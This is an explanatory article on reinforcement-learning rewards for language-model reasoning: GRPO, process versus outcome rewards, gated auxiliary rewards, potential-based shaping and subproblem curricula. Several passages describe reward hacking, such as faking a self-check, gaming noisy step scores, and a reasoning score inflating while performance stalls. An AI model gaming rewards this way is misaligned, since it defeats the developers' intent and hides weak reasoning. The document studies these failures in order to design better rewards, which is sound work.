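# Rewarding problem simplification, modular planning and self-verification when training language models by reinforcement learning

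## Why a reward for the right answer leaves the reasoning unsupervised

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a score for the attempt (the reward), and is adjusted so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. AI developers have used it at scale since 2022 on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. For mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from an automatic check of the final answer, which doesn't score the reasoning that led to it. Some researchers therefore add rewards for solving a simpler version of the problem first, planning the solution in separate parts, or checking the result.

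An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer or program is correct. An auxiliary reward is one that developers add to the outcome reward to encourage a chosen feature of how the model works. A process reward is an auxiliary reward computed from a step, plan, subproblem or check in the model's intermediate work.

### The training loop

One example of a training problem is to count the integers from 1 to 1000 that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The answer is 266. During training, the model receives the question and writes a complete attempt, called a rollout, which normally begins with a chain of thought, the reasoning text before the answer. The model draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so rollouts on the same question differ, and the training program collects a group of them.

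A verifier, which is a program or model that judges whether an answer, proof or step is correct, then scores each rollout. Here it only has to compare a number with 266 and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For coding problems, it runs the generated code against a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program does the checking and its result is the reward. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making RLVR popular.

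The scores still have to become changes in the model. Each rollout gets an advantage, which measures how much better it scored than some baseline and sets how strongly training reinforces it. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm that much later work uses, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the baseline is the average of the group. For rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$,

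$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over all rollouts on the same question. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the counting problem and two of them end in 266. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the two correct rollouts and lowers it in the other six. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go, and a penalty term keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

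GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needed a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate the baseline. GRPO avoids the second network by sampling more rollouts per question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 and scored them with a trained reward model; the switch to plain answer checks came later. Training on about 144,000 questions raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

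### Two gaps in the signal

In the outcome version of GRPO, all tokens of a rollout share one advantage. A rollout on the counting problem might multiply 1000 by 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, because half of all integers are odd, two thirds of those are not multiples of 3, and four fifths of what remains are not multiples of 5. The result is 266.67, and the rollout drops the fraction. The answer is right, so the verifier returns 1, but nothing justifies rounding down. The same method gives 265 for the integers from 1 to 997, where the true count is still 266. Training reinforces the unjustified rounding as strongly as the sound steps before it.

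Rewarding only the final answer can also penalize good reasoning. A rollout with a faultless plan and one multiplication error at the end scores 0, and training makes the plan less likely along with the error. Yang and colleagues list models being "right for the wrong reasons" among the drawbacks of sparse rewards, which arrive only at the end of an attempt.

The other gap appears on hard problems. If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, however close some attempts came. This is common at the edge of a model's ability. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail all 64 rollouts in a group about 53% of the time, and one that solves it once in a thousand tries will do so about 94% of the time. Longer solutions make this worse, because the chance of getting every step right shrinks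 exponentially with the number of steps. Real steps are not independent, but if they were, a model that got each step right 90% of the time would finish a twenty-step solution correctly about 12% of the time and a fifty-step solution about 0.5% of the time.

The advantages are also all zero when every rollout in a group succeeds. This hardly matters for the answer, but it means that training doesn't correct any bad reasoning in those rollouts.

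### Simplifying, planning in parts and checking

A careful person would probably solve the counting problem differently. Divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 repeats every 30 integers, so it helps to count a single block first. From 1 to 30, there are 8 integers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5: 1, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29. This is simplification, the replacement of a problem with an easier one whose solution helps with the original. It can help when every rollout fails on the original problem, because a model that never reaches 266 may well reach 8, which a verifier can also check.

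We can use the block to plan the count. The 33 full blocks up to 990 contribute 33 × 8 = 264, and the integers from 991 to 1000 contribute two more, 991 and 997, for a total of 266. This plan is modular because its parts, or modules, can be written and checked separately. The count within a block, the number of blocks and the count in the leftover stretch can each be right or wrong independently of the others. A reward computed for each module could penalize only the modules that contain errors.

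A second method, inclusion-exclusion, then checks the answer. It subtracts the multiples of 2, 3 and 5, adds back the numbers subtracted twice, and corrects for those added back too often: 1000 − 500 − 333 − 200 + 166 + 100 + 66 − 33 = 266, which matches the first result. When a model judges in this way whether its own answer or proof is correct, it is called self-verification. The same check on the range from 1 to 997 would have shown that the rounding recipe was wrong.

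All three behaviours can be hard to reward because a reward measures some trace of the behaviour in the text, not the behaviour itself. A model could write that it is checking its result and then copy out the same calculation. This would be reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose. Yang and colleagues give the classic example of a boat-racing game in which the program earned points for collecting items as well as for winning, and learned to circle a small area collecting the same items for ever. They also point out that each added reward term creates a new opportunity for hacking, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer less to exploit. An auxiliary reward therefore provides a denser but less reliable signal, and the loss of reliability depends partly on how developers weight it against the outcome reward.

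### Early comparisons of process and outcome supervision

The idea of supervising the working is older than RLVR. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first systematic comparison on a language task, at the AI company DeepMind. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in two ways. In the process-based version the model imitated complete solutions written by people. In the outcome-based version it started from a handful of worked examples, generated 96 solutions per problem, and trained on those that ended in the correct answer, over several rounds. (This is expert iteration, a simpler form of reinforcement learning than GRPO.)

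The process-based and outcome-based models gave wrong final answers about equally often (22.3% and 23.5%). But among problems with a correct final answer, human annotators found at least one bad step in 11.4% of the process-based model's solutions and 19.8% of the outcome-based model's. In one such solution to a word problem about face masks, the outcome-based model correctly multiplied 6 masks a day by 2 days, but explained the step by stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The direction of the difference between the models is credible, but its exact size is much less so because annotators often disagreed. Requiring both annotators to object gives 4.8% for the process-based model and 7.9% for the outcome-based model, while requiring only one gives 18.0% and 31.7%.

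Uesato and colleagues also trained two kinds of scorer. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution will end in the right answer. A process reward model scores individual reasoning steps, and theirs was trained on human labels marking where each solution first went wrong. When they used the scorers as the reward in reinforcement learning, the process reward model had no advantage, with 3.8% of correct answers containing a bad step, against 3.4% for the outcome reward model. This seems to be because the outcome reward model had learned to check steps without being trained on step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other fields, bad conduct can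 raise the score, as when a system manipulates users into reporting satisfaction, and training on outcomes would not teach a scorer to penalize it.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied the question in *Let's Verify Step by Step* with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, across 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems. A process reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and scored each solution by the product of these probabilities. Choosing from up to 1,860 candidate solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. It beat both an outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the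 models could not have seen, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

The two large reward models had been trained on different data, so comparing them could not isolate the effect of step-level supervision. Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step-level supervision still performed better at every data size. They attributed this to credit assignment, since a label that locates the first error provides more information than one that only indicates an error somewhere in the solution.

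*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) claimed that rewarding each step benefits alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. It argued that this method directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas a reward for outcomes relies on a proxy that a model may learn to exploit. Safety methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax. Here the safer method also performed better, so the tax was negative. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), repeated the claim but added "at least in the math domain".

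Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their experiment measured only how well a scorer chooses among finished solutions. It does not show how well the scorer would work during training, when the model adapts to it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys later work and finds that the advantage of process reward models is much less clear in reinforcement learning than in selection. In reinforcement learning, outcome rewards sometimes do better, and models can game noisy step scores.

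A method for rewarding individual steps during training already existed. *DeepSeekMath* describes a process version of GRPO in which a process reward model scores each step of each rollout. The algorithm normalises these scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. Tokens in the same rollout can therefore have different advantages, and a group of rollouts that all fail can still provide a training signal.

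### Kinds of reward

Many more kinds of reward for reasoning have since appeared. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) sorts them by where the score comes from. A rule-based reward applies a fixed test, such as comparing an answer with 266. A model-based reward comes from a trained scorer. In self-reward, the model being trained supplies the feedback. The paper further divides trained scorers by architecture (some output a number, others write a critique), by whether they score whole answers or steps, and by what the score means.

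They divide only the model-based class into outcome and process, but a program can check steps too. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds solutions from components with declared inputs and outputs, and tests every step against those declarations. Counting the integers from 1 to 30 by brute force would be the same kind of check. Such checks need no step labels and involve no prediction, but they cover only properties that someone has managed to specify.

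Some step scorers estimate whether a step is correct. Others estimate its value, the probability that an attempt continuing from that step will reach the right answer. Developers like value scorers because they need no human labels; a program samples continuations from the step and counts how many succeed. But a step's value can differ from its correctness. In the counting problem, the remark that 1000 is 2³ × 5³ is true but doesn't advance the solution. Almost every continuation from rounding 266.67 down to 266 ends in the right answer, so a value-based process reward would give that step nearly full credit even though the rounding is unjustified.

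## How an auxiliary reward is combined with the reward for a correct answer

The simplest way to combine an auxiliary reward with the outcome reward is a weighted sum. Let $c$ be 1 if a rollout's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be 1 if the rollout shows the feature that developers want and 0 otherwise. With a weight $w$ on the feature, the total reward is

$$r = c + w f$$

Suppose the feature is a check by a second method, and the model produces four rollouts for the counting problem. Rollouts A and B both reach the correct answer, 266, but only B checks it. C and D both give wrong answers, but only C includes a check. GRPO first subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward. The table shows the result for three versions of the sum and for a gated reward, which rewards the check only when the answer is correct.

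| Rollout | Outcome reward only | Sum, $w$ = 0.5 | Sum, $w$ = 1.2 | Gate, $w$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, no check | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.375 |
| B: right, with check | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 0.875 |
| C: wrong, with check | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.1 | −0.625 |
| D: wrong, no check | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1.1 | −0.625 |

With a weight of 0.5, training favours both right answers over both wrong ones, though it penalizes C only a third as much as D. With a weight of 1.2, training makes the wrong answer C more likely and the right answer A less likely. C earns $w$ and A earns 1, so C earns more than A whenever the weight exceeds 1. Several small bonuses can have the same effect, since a wrong answer that collects four bonuses of 0.3 also earns 1.2.

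The gated reward in the last column is

$$r = c\,(1 + w f)$$

Now a wrong answer gets zero reward regardless of what else it contains, so no weight can raise C's reward above A's. The drawback is that C's check gets no reward even if it was sound and the error was elsewhere.

A plain product, $r = c f$, is stricter because it gives A the same zero reward as C and D. Training therefore discourages a right answer without a check as strongly as a wrong one. *InftyThink+* (2026), a method for very long reasoning, multiplies a reward for solving the task by a reward for brevity. DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained to write and assess proofs, also uses a product of rewards.

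Even with a gate, training can favour a less accurate model. The average gated reward is the probability of a right answer plus the weight $w$ times the probability of a right answer that has the feature. With $w = 0.5$, a model that is right 80% of the time and never checks its answers has an average reward of 0.8, while a model that is right 60% of the time and always checks has an average of 0.9.

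### When all answers in a group are right or all are wrong

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the mixed group above, this scales all four values by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. When all four answers are wrong, the division cancels the weight on the auxiliary reward.

Suppose all four rollouts fail and two of them contain a check. Under the weighted sum, the rewards are 0, $w$, $w$ and 0. Their mean is $w/2$, so each reward differs from it by $w/2$ and the standard deviation is also $w/2$. The advantages are therefore

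$$\frac{\pm\, w/2}{w/2} = \pm 1$$

for any positive weight. A bonus of 0.001 pushes the model towards checking as strongly as a bonus of 1. (Many implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, but this only matters if the bonus is about as small as the constant.)

More generally, if a share $p$ of the rollouts has the feature, those rollouts get an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and the others get $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If the feature appears in one failed rollout out of eight, that rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65, so training reinforces rare features most strongly.

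The same thing happens to a gated reward when all four answers are right. The rewards are 1, $1+w$, $1+w$ and 1, and the advantages are again plus or minus 1. When all four answers are wrong, the gated rewards are all zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. A gate therefore removes the training signal on the hardest problems, and providing a signal there is one of the main reasons for adding an auxiliary reward. A sum keeps that signal, but such a group provides no evidence that the feature is linked to a correct answer.

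Such groups are common on easy and hard problems, so the auxiliary reward often determines the whole update there, even when its weight is small.

One remedy is to skip the division. The advantages in the group of failures then become plus or minus $w/2$, so a small weight has a small effect. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *GDPO* that DeepSeek-V3.2 and a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO both skip it for a different reason, which is that the division distorts how much the model learns from problems of different difficulty.

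The researchers also tested GRPO without its division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call external tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, the model produced the correct format 76% of the time with standard GRPO and 0% of the time without the division. The researchers attribute the failure to unstable training. The division may also have helped the model learn the format, by amplifying the small format reward in groups where the correctness scores were equal.

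### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues, who work at the chip company NVIDIA, propose a different remedy. Their algorithm, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), computes a separate advantage for each reward and applies the weights afterwards:

$$A_i = \frac{c_i - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)} + w\,\frac{f_i - \text{mean}(f)}{\text{std}(f)}$$

It then rescales these sums across the whole batch of questions, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

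For rollouts A to D, the correctness part is 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the check part is −1, 1, 1 and −1. With a weight of 0.5, the totals are 0.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If all four answers are wrong, the correctness part is zero and the totals are plus or minus the weight $w$. Under GDPO, the weight matters in such groups because the final rescaling uses a batch that also contains other groups.

The researchers were mainly concerned with a different problem, that summing the rewards first loses information. In a group of two rollouts with two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO gives the same pair of advantages whether the better rollout earns one reward or both. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves that two rollouts with the same weighted total always get the same advantage, however the total is made up. *Decomposer* (2026), on turning symbolic music into programs, adds that the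 reward that varies most can dominate a sum. For example, a style score from 0 to 10, even weighted by 0.5, could easily outweigh a correctness reward of 0 or 1.

Separate normalisation has a weakness of its own, however. Under GDPO, a wrong answer with the feature beats a right answer without it whenever

$$w > \frac{\text{std}(f)}{\text{std}(c)}$$

With a plain sum, the limit on the auxiliary reward's weight is always 1. Under GDPO, the limit changes from group to group and drops when the rewarded feature is rare. For example, if four of eight rollouts are right and only one, a wrong one, contains a check, the limit is about 0.66, so a weight of 0.7 would be safe in a plain sum but not under GDPO.

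On the tool-calling task, GDPO did better than GRPO on both rewards. Average accuracy was 32.8% against 30.2%, and the share of outputs in the correct format was 80.7% against 76.3%.

### Experiments with gated rewards

Liu, Dong and colleagues also compared smaller weights with a gate. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. Under GRPO, the share of answers over the limit on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, changed by less than half a percentage point, and it rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

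The results under GDPO were similarly insensitive to the weight, so dividing by the standard deviation cannot fully explain this. The researchers point to the difference in difficulty between the two rewards. Writing less is much easier than solving more problems, and a model may learn the easier behaviour almost completely even when the reward for it is small.

They then paid the length reward only for correct answers. The table shows the results on AIME.

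| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate improved accuracy with both algorithms, but the model stayed within the limit less often. Only the model trained with GDPO and the gate was more accurate than the untrained model.

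The length of an answer is at least easy to measure. A score for the quality of reasoning usually comes from a trained model, which gives the model in training more room to exploit its errors. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, tested a gate on such a score for programming problems. An earlier version of their paper called the method Posterior-GRPO. To build the scorer, they had a language model write reasoning for programming problems, then write improved and deliberately damaged versions of it. The damaged versions contained factual errors, logical gaps or poor transitions, and the scorer learned to prefer the better version of each pair. The total reward is

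$$r = \text{format} + c + c\,q$$

where $c$ is 1 only if the program passes every test and $q$ is the scorer's rating of the reasoning, from 0 to 1.

A 7-billion-parameter coding model averaged 50.4% on a range of programming benchmarks before training, 54.9% after GRPO with only the format and outcome rewards, and 58.5% with the gated score added. To isolate the gate's effect, Fan and colleagues tried two alternatives for 500 training steps. One added $q$ to every rollout's reward, and the other multiplied $q$ by the fraction of tests passed. Both did worse than the strict gate on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Plain addition did worst, with the reasoning score rising to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while programming performance stagnated. The score rose gradually and stayed moderate when the gate was used.

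This is good evidence that a gate is better than a sum with equal weights, which gives a wrong program with perfectly rated reasoning the same reward as a right one with the worst rating. The comparison did not include a sum with a smaller weight on the reasoning score. The scorer was also weak. On 219 pairs that people had checked by hand, it picked the better reasoning only 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A gate may matter less with a more reliable scorer.

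Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, used a gate with a scorer that they call a thinking reward model. They trained it on 103,000 pairs of reasoning traces that all ended in correct answers, so it could not simply learn to recognize right answers. A larger language model had chosen the better trace in each pair by comparing how well the traces were organised, how sound their steps were and how much they repeated themselves. The reward is

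$$r = c\,\big(1 - \alpha + \alpha\,\sigma(q)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the score $q$ into the range from 0 to 1. With $\alpha$ = 0.2, a right answer earns between 0.8 and 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. At most, then, this reward could favour a model with about a fifth fewer right answers if its reasoning scored much better.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models with the gated thinking reward, and the average accuracy of each was about 2 to 4 percentage points higher than with the outcome reward alone, on both mathematics and other subjects. They also tested an existing process reward model, ReasonFlux-PRM, with the same gate. For their 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on non-mathematical questions was 27.9% with the outcome reward alone, 30.1% with ReasonFlux-PRM and 31.1% with the thinking reward model. ReasonFlux-PRM, which is built on different principles, therefore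 produced about two thirds of the gain. These comparisons change the scorer but keep the gate fixed, so they don't show how much the gate contributed.

### Reducing the weight during training

Another option is to start with a positive weight and lower it to zero:

$$r = c + w(t)\,f, \qquad w(t) \to 0$$

where $t$ is the training step. The bonus makes the behaviour common enough early on for the outcome reward to show whether it helps. After the weight reaches zero, only correct answers earn reward, so a behaviour that lowers accuracy should fade. One that neither helps nor hurts may persist because nothing discourages it. The company Moonshot AI used this approach to teach its Kimi model to divide work among parallel agents.

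In GRPO, if all the answers in a group are wrong, a check gets an advantage of plus or minus 1 at any positive bonus weight. The bonus therefore keeps its full effect as its weight is lowered, then stops abruptly when the weight reaches zero. Normalising the rewards separately avoids this, as does not dividing by the standard deviation.

Some schedules never reach zero. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, combine a gate with a declining bonus for concise reasoning:

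$$r = c\,\big[1 + \alpha\, q\,(s + d)\big], \qquad s = e^{-t/T}$$

Here $q$ is the conciseness score from a trained scorer and $T$ is the total number of training steps. The term $d$ is larger when more of the group's answers are right, so that the pressure to be brief is weaker on hard problems. The term $s$ falls only from 1 to about 0.37 over training. If every answer in the group is right, $d$ is about 2.72, so the multiplier on conciseness falls only from about 3.7 to 3.1, and GRPO's division cancels even that reduction.

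In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, replacing the gate with a weighted sum lowered the outcome reward on validation problems by 9.8%, and removing the decline lowered it by 3.9%. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 42.5% with the full method, compared with 39.3% for GRPO on the outcome reward alone. The full method also shortened answers by about a fifth, but its accuracy was slightly lower on two of the five benchmarks, including MATH-500.

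### Giving credit only to the plan or the check

All the schemes so far give every token in a rollout the same advantage. If C earns a bonus for its check, training also reinforces the faulty arithmetic before it. Developers can avoid this by applying the bonus only to the tokens of the check:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{c} + w\, m_{i,t}\, A_i^{f}$$

Here $t$ indexes the tokens in rollout $i$, $A_i^{c}$ and $A_i^{f}$ are the rollout's separate advantages for correctness and for the check, and $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for tokens inside the check and 0 elsewhere. With a weight of 0.5, the tokens in C's check get an advantage of −0.5 and the rest of C's tokens get −1. If all four answers are wrong, only tokens in the checks can have a nonzero advantage.

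Rollout A has no check, so this method has no tokens on which to place a penalty for leaving one out. A keeps its full advantage of 1, compared with 0.5 when the bonus applies to the whole rollout. The method is therefore better suited to rewarding the quality of a plan or check than to rewarding its inclusion. It also needs a reliable way to find where the plan or check begins and ends.

*BoT-GRPO* (2026) uses a related formula, in which each token's reward is a weighted sum of a score for the whole rollout and a local score for that token. For web interface code, a program analyses the code to locate the faulty lines. For mathematics, a language model judges each step, and all steps after the first wrong one get a local score of 0, so that the model gets no local reward for reasoning correctly from an error.

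The process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* spreads credit more widely, because a high score for a check at the end of a response also raises the advantage of everything written before it.

### Potential-based shaping

It is possible to reward intermediate steps without changing which behaviour is best overall. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), well before language models used such rewards. Their method assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state $s$. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the potential could be an estimate of the chance of reaching the right answer from there. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

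$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. The theorem states that a policy, meaning a rule for choosing each next step, is optimal with these extra rewards exactly when it is optimal without them. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For any extra reward that doesn't have this form, there is some task in which adding it makes every optimal policy for the new reward suboptimal for the original one.

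Training on reasoning problems often uses no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$. In a rollout that starts at the prompt $s_0$ and finishes at $s_T$, every potential between the two then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If finished rollouts have a potential of zero, the shaping rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every rollout in the group, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. In a version of GRPO that compares whole rollouts, these rewards therefore have no effect. They can only move credit between steps, which requires an algorithm that gives different steps different advantages.

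Suppose the model has an estimated 25% chance of solving the counting problem. A rollout correctly counts 8 integers in the first block, which raises the estimate to 70%. It then miscounts the blocks, which lowers the estimate to 10%, and finishes with a wrong answer. Its three extra rewards are +0.45, −0.60 and −0.10, which add up to −0.25. Another rollout counts the blocks correctly, reaching an estimate of 95%, and finishes with the right answer. Its extra rewards are +0.45, +0.25 and −0.95, which also add up to −0.25. The total rewards of the two rollouts therefore still differ by exactly 1, because of the outcome reward, but the first rollout receives its −0.60 at the step where it went wrong.

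A bonus for including a check does not work this way, since its total differs between rollouts. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless use the theorem to argue that their thinking reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. In their derivation, the potential of a finished rollout is its reasoning score, which isn't zero and differs between rollouts, so the argument above does not apply. The outcome reward is the same for all right answers, but their gated reward is larger for those with higher reasoning scores, so some policies that were optimal under the outcome reward no longer are. Wrong answers still don't become optimal on any problem that the model could solve.

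Even a valid guarantee of this kind would apply only to the best possible policy, so we could infer little from it about how training goes. With the weighted sum and a weight of 1.2, the best rollout is still B, which is correct and contains a check. But a model that cannot yet produce B reliably will learn to prefer the wrong answer in C to the correct answer in A.

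## Rewarding progress on simpler versions of a problem

Developers can reward a model for solving simpler versions of a problem, or for producing simplifications that prove useful. Most methods reward the solving. On the counting problem, the training program would supply the simpler question, which covers only 1 to 30, and reward the model for a correct count. A model trained this way may become better at mathematics without becoming more likely to look for a simpler case on its own.

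Methods that reward progress on simpler versions of a problem usually aim to get a training signal from problems on which every rollout fails. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts at 147 of 2,000 competition problems. TD-Grokking (2026), one method for such problems, decomposes them recursively.

### Training on easier integrals

In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) had a model write its own integration practice problems. The model turned each hard integral into several easier ones, then simplified those, up to three levels deep. Asking only for easier versions gave repetitive results, so they suggested three to five random changes each time, such as lowering an exponent, and asked for ten variants at once. They also varied the sampling randomness and told the model to think like Euler or Gauss.

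GRPO then trained the model on these variants, with one reward for a correct answer and another for putting it in the required format. Neither reward depended on how good the variants were.

A program checked the answers numerically. If $F$ is a correct integral of $f$, then $F(b) - F(a)$ equals the area under $f$ between $a$ and $b$, which a computer can estimate directly. The program compared the two values on five short intervals at random places between −10 and 10, and accepted an answer if they agreed to within 1% on all five. This required no answer key, so the model could practise on integrals that came without solutions.

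In the main experiment, the researchers generated about 5,000 variants of ten integrals and used them to train Llama 3.2 3B. They tested it on 100 other integrals, chosen because the larger model GPT-4o could solve them and the small model could not. Training with the variants raised accuracy from 1% to 82%. When the researchers trained on the ten original integrals alone, accuracy never exceeded 3% and fell to zero within 30 steps.

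This is strong evidence that the model needed some problems it could solve. The evidence that simplification itself helped is weaker, because one run had 5,000 problems and the other had ten. Accuracy also kept rising as the number of variants grew, so some of the gain may have come from more practice. A run on thousands of unrelated integrals of mixed difficulty would have separated the effect of simplification from that of practice.

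Simonds and Yoshiyama also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 9,000 variants of past questions from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. Its score on the 2025 qualifying exam rose from 50% to 73%. For each question the model still missed, they generated about 800 variants of it and trained the model on them for 100 steps, which raised the score to 90%. However, they counted a question as solved if the model produced a correct solution at any point in this process, so the 90% isn't comparable with a score from single attempts. A fairer comparison is with the model's score from 100 attempts before this extra training, which was also lower than 90%.

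### Simplifications that follow from a rule

LADDER does not test whether a variant is really easier than its parent. Simonds and Yoshiyama give this example of a path through one of their trees:

$$\int \frac{x^2+1}{x^4+2x^2+1}\,dx \;\to\; \int \frac{x^2}{x^4+1}\,dx \;\to\; \int \frac{1}{x^2+1}\,dx \;\to\; \int \frac{1}{x^2}\,dx$$

The first denominator is $(x^2+1)^2$, so the original integrand is $1/(x^2+1)$ and the answer is $\arctan x$. The supposedly easier second integral is much harder, because it requires factoring $x^4+1$ and splitting the fraction. The third is the original problem in a simpler form.

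About 8% of the variants in the Llama experiment were too hard for a symbolic algebra program to solve within five seconds, and many more were harder than the problems they were derived from. These variants wasted computation but probably did little other harm, since a problem doesn't contribute to the GRPO update if every rollout fails.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VERIFY-RL*, tried to guarantee useful simplifications by working with derivatives, where the rules of calculus already split a problem into parts. They required every subproblem to meet three conditions:

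- It has fewer nested functions than its parent.
- Its derivative appears as a factor or term in the parent's derivative.
- It follows from the chain, product or sum rule.

For example, the chain rule reduces differentiating $\sin(\cos(\tan x^2))$ to differentiating $\cos(\tan x^2)$, then $\tan x^2$, and finally $x^2$. Each derivative is a factor of the one before it, so solving a simpler problem gives part of the answer to the harder one.

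The guarantee of simplicity is incomplete. Qasim and colleagues measure a product's depth by its most deeply nested factor, so $x \sin(x^2)$ and its factor $\sin(x^2)$ both have depth 2. Their definition requires depth to decrease strictly for products, but their proof shows only that it doesn't increase.

In one study, researchers created 847 training problems from 50 hard ones and trained four models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on them in order of difficulty. A correct derivative earned a reward of 1, and a properly formatted answer earned another 0.1. The model with the largest gain, which they call Qwen3-1.5B, improved from 57.0% to 79.6% overall and from 32% to 68% on the hardest level.

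The baseline is the untrained model, so these gains include whatever ordinary reinforcement learning would have achieved. Comparisons between trained models are more informative. Accuracy was 60.2% when arbitrary easier problems replaced the derived ones, 69.2% when a subproblem's solution did not have to appear in its parent's, and 70.2% when the derived problems were in random order. The lower accuracy with arbitrary problems suggests that practice on easy problems helps little unless they are related to the target.

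These figures need caution, however. With only 20 test problems per level, a single pass can only give multiples of 5%, so the reported 32% and 68% could be averages over several passes. Qasim and colleagues also report that 21.6% of decompositions written by a language model, as in LADDER, failed at least one condition, and estimate that this would lower accuracy by 4.8 points. They calculated this by multiplying 21.6% by their own gain of 22.6 points rather than by training a model on the faulty decompositions.

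### Partial credit within one attempt

LADDER and VERIFY-RL turn each simpler problem into a separate training example. In *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead put a sequence of subproblems in one prompt, like the parts of an exam question. They call their method subproblem curriculum reinforcement learning (SCRL).

In SCRL, a language model first reads a reference solution to the hard problem and writes four subproblems of increasing difficulty, each with a checkable answer, ending with the original problem. The model in training sees all four and answers them in order, in marked sections of its response. A program checks each answer, and SCRL gives credit only for the answers before the first mistake. SCRL then compares rollouts separately on each subproblem and applies the resulting advantage only to the tokens of the answer to that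 subproblem.

In the counting example, the three subproblems are to find the count from 1 to 30 (which is 8), from 1 to 990 (264) and from 1 to 1000 (266). None of the four rollouts in the table gets the final answer right, but three solve the first subproblem. The table shows advantages before GRPO divides them by the standard deviation.

| Rollout | Answers | Rewards | Advantage, part 1 | Advantage, part 2 | Advantage, part 3 |
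|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 264, 265 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 8, 256, 258 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 8, 272, 274 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
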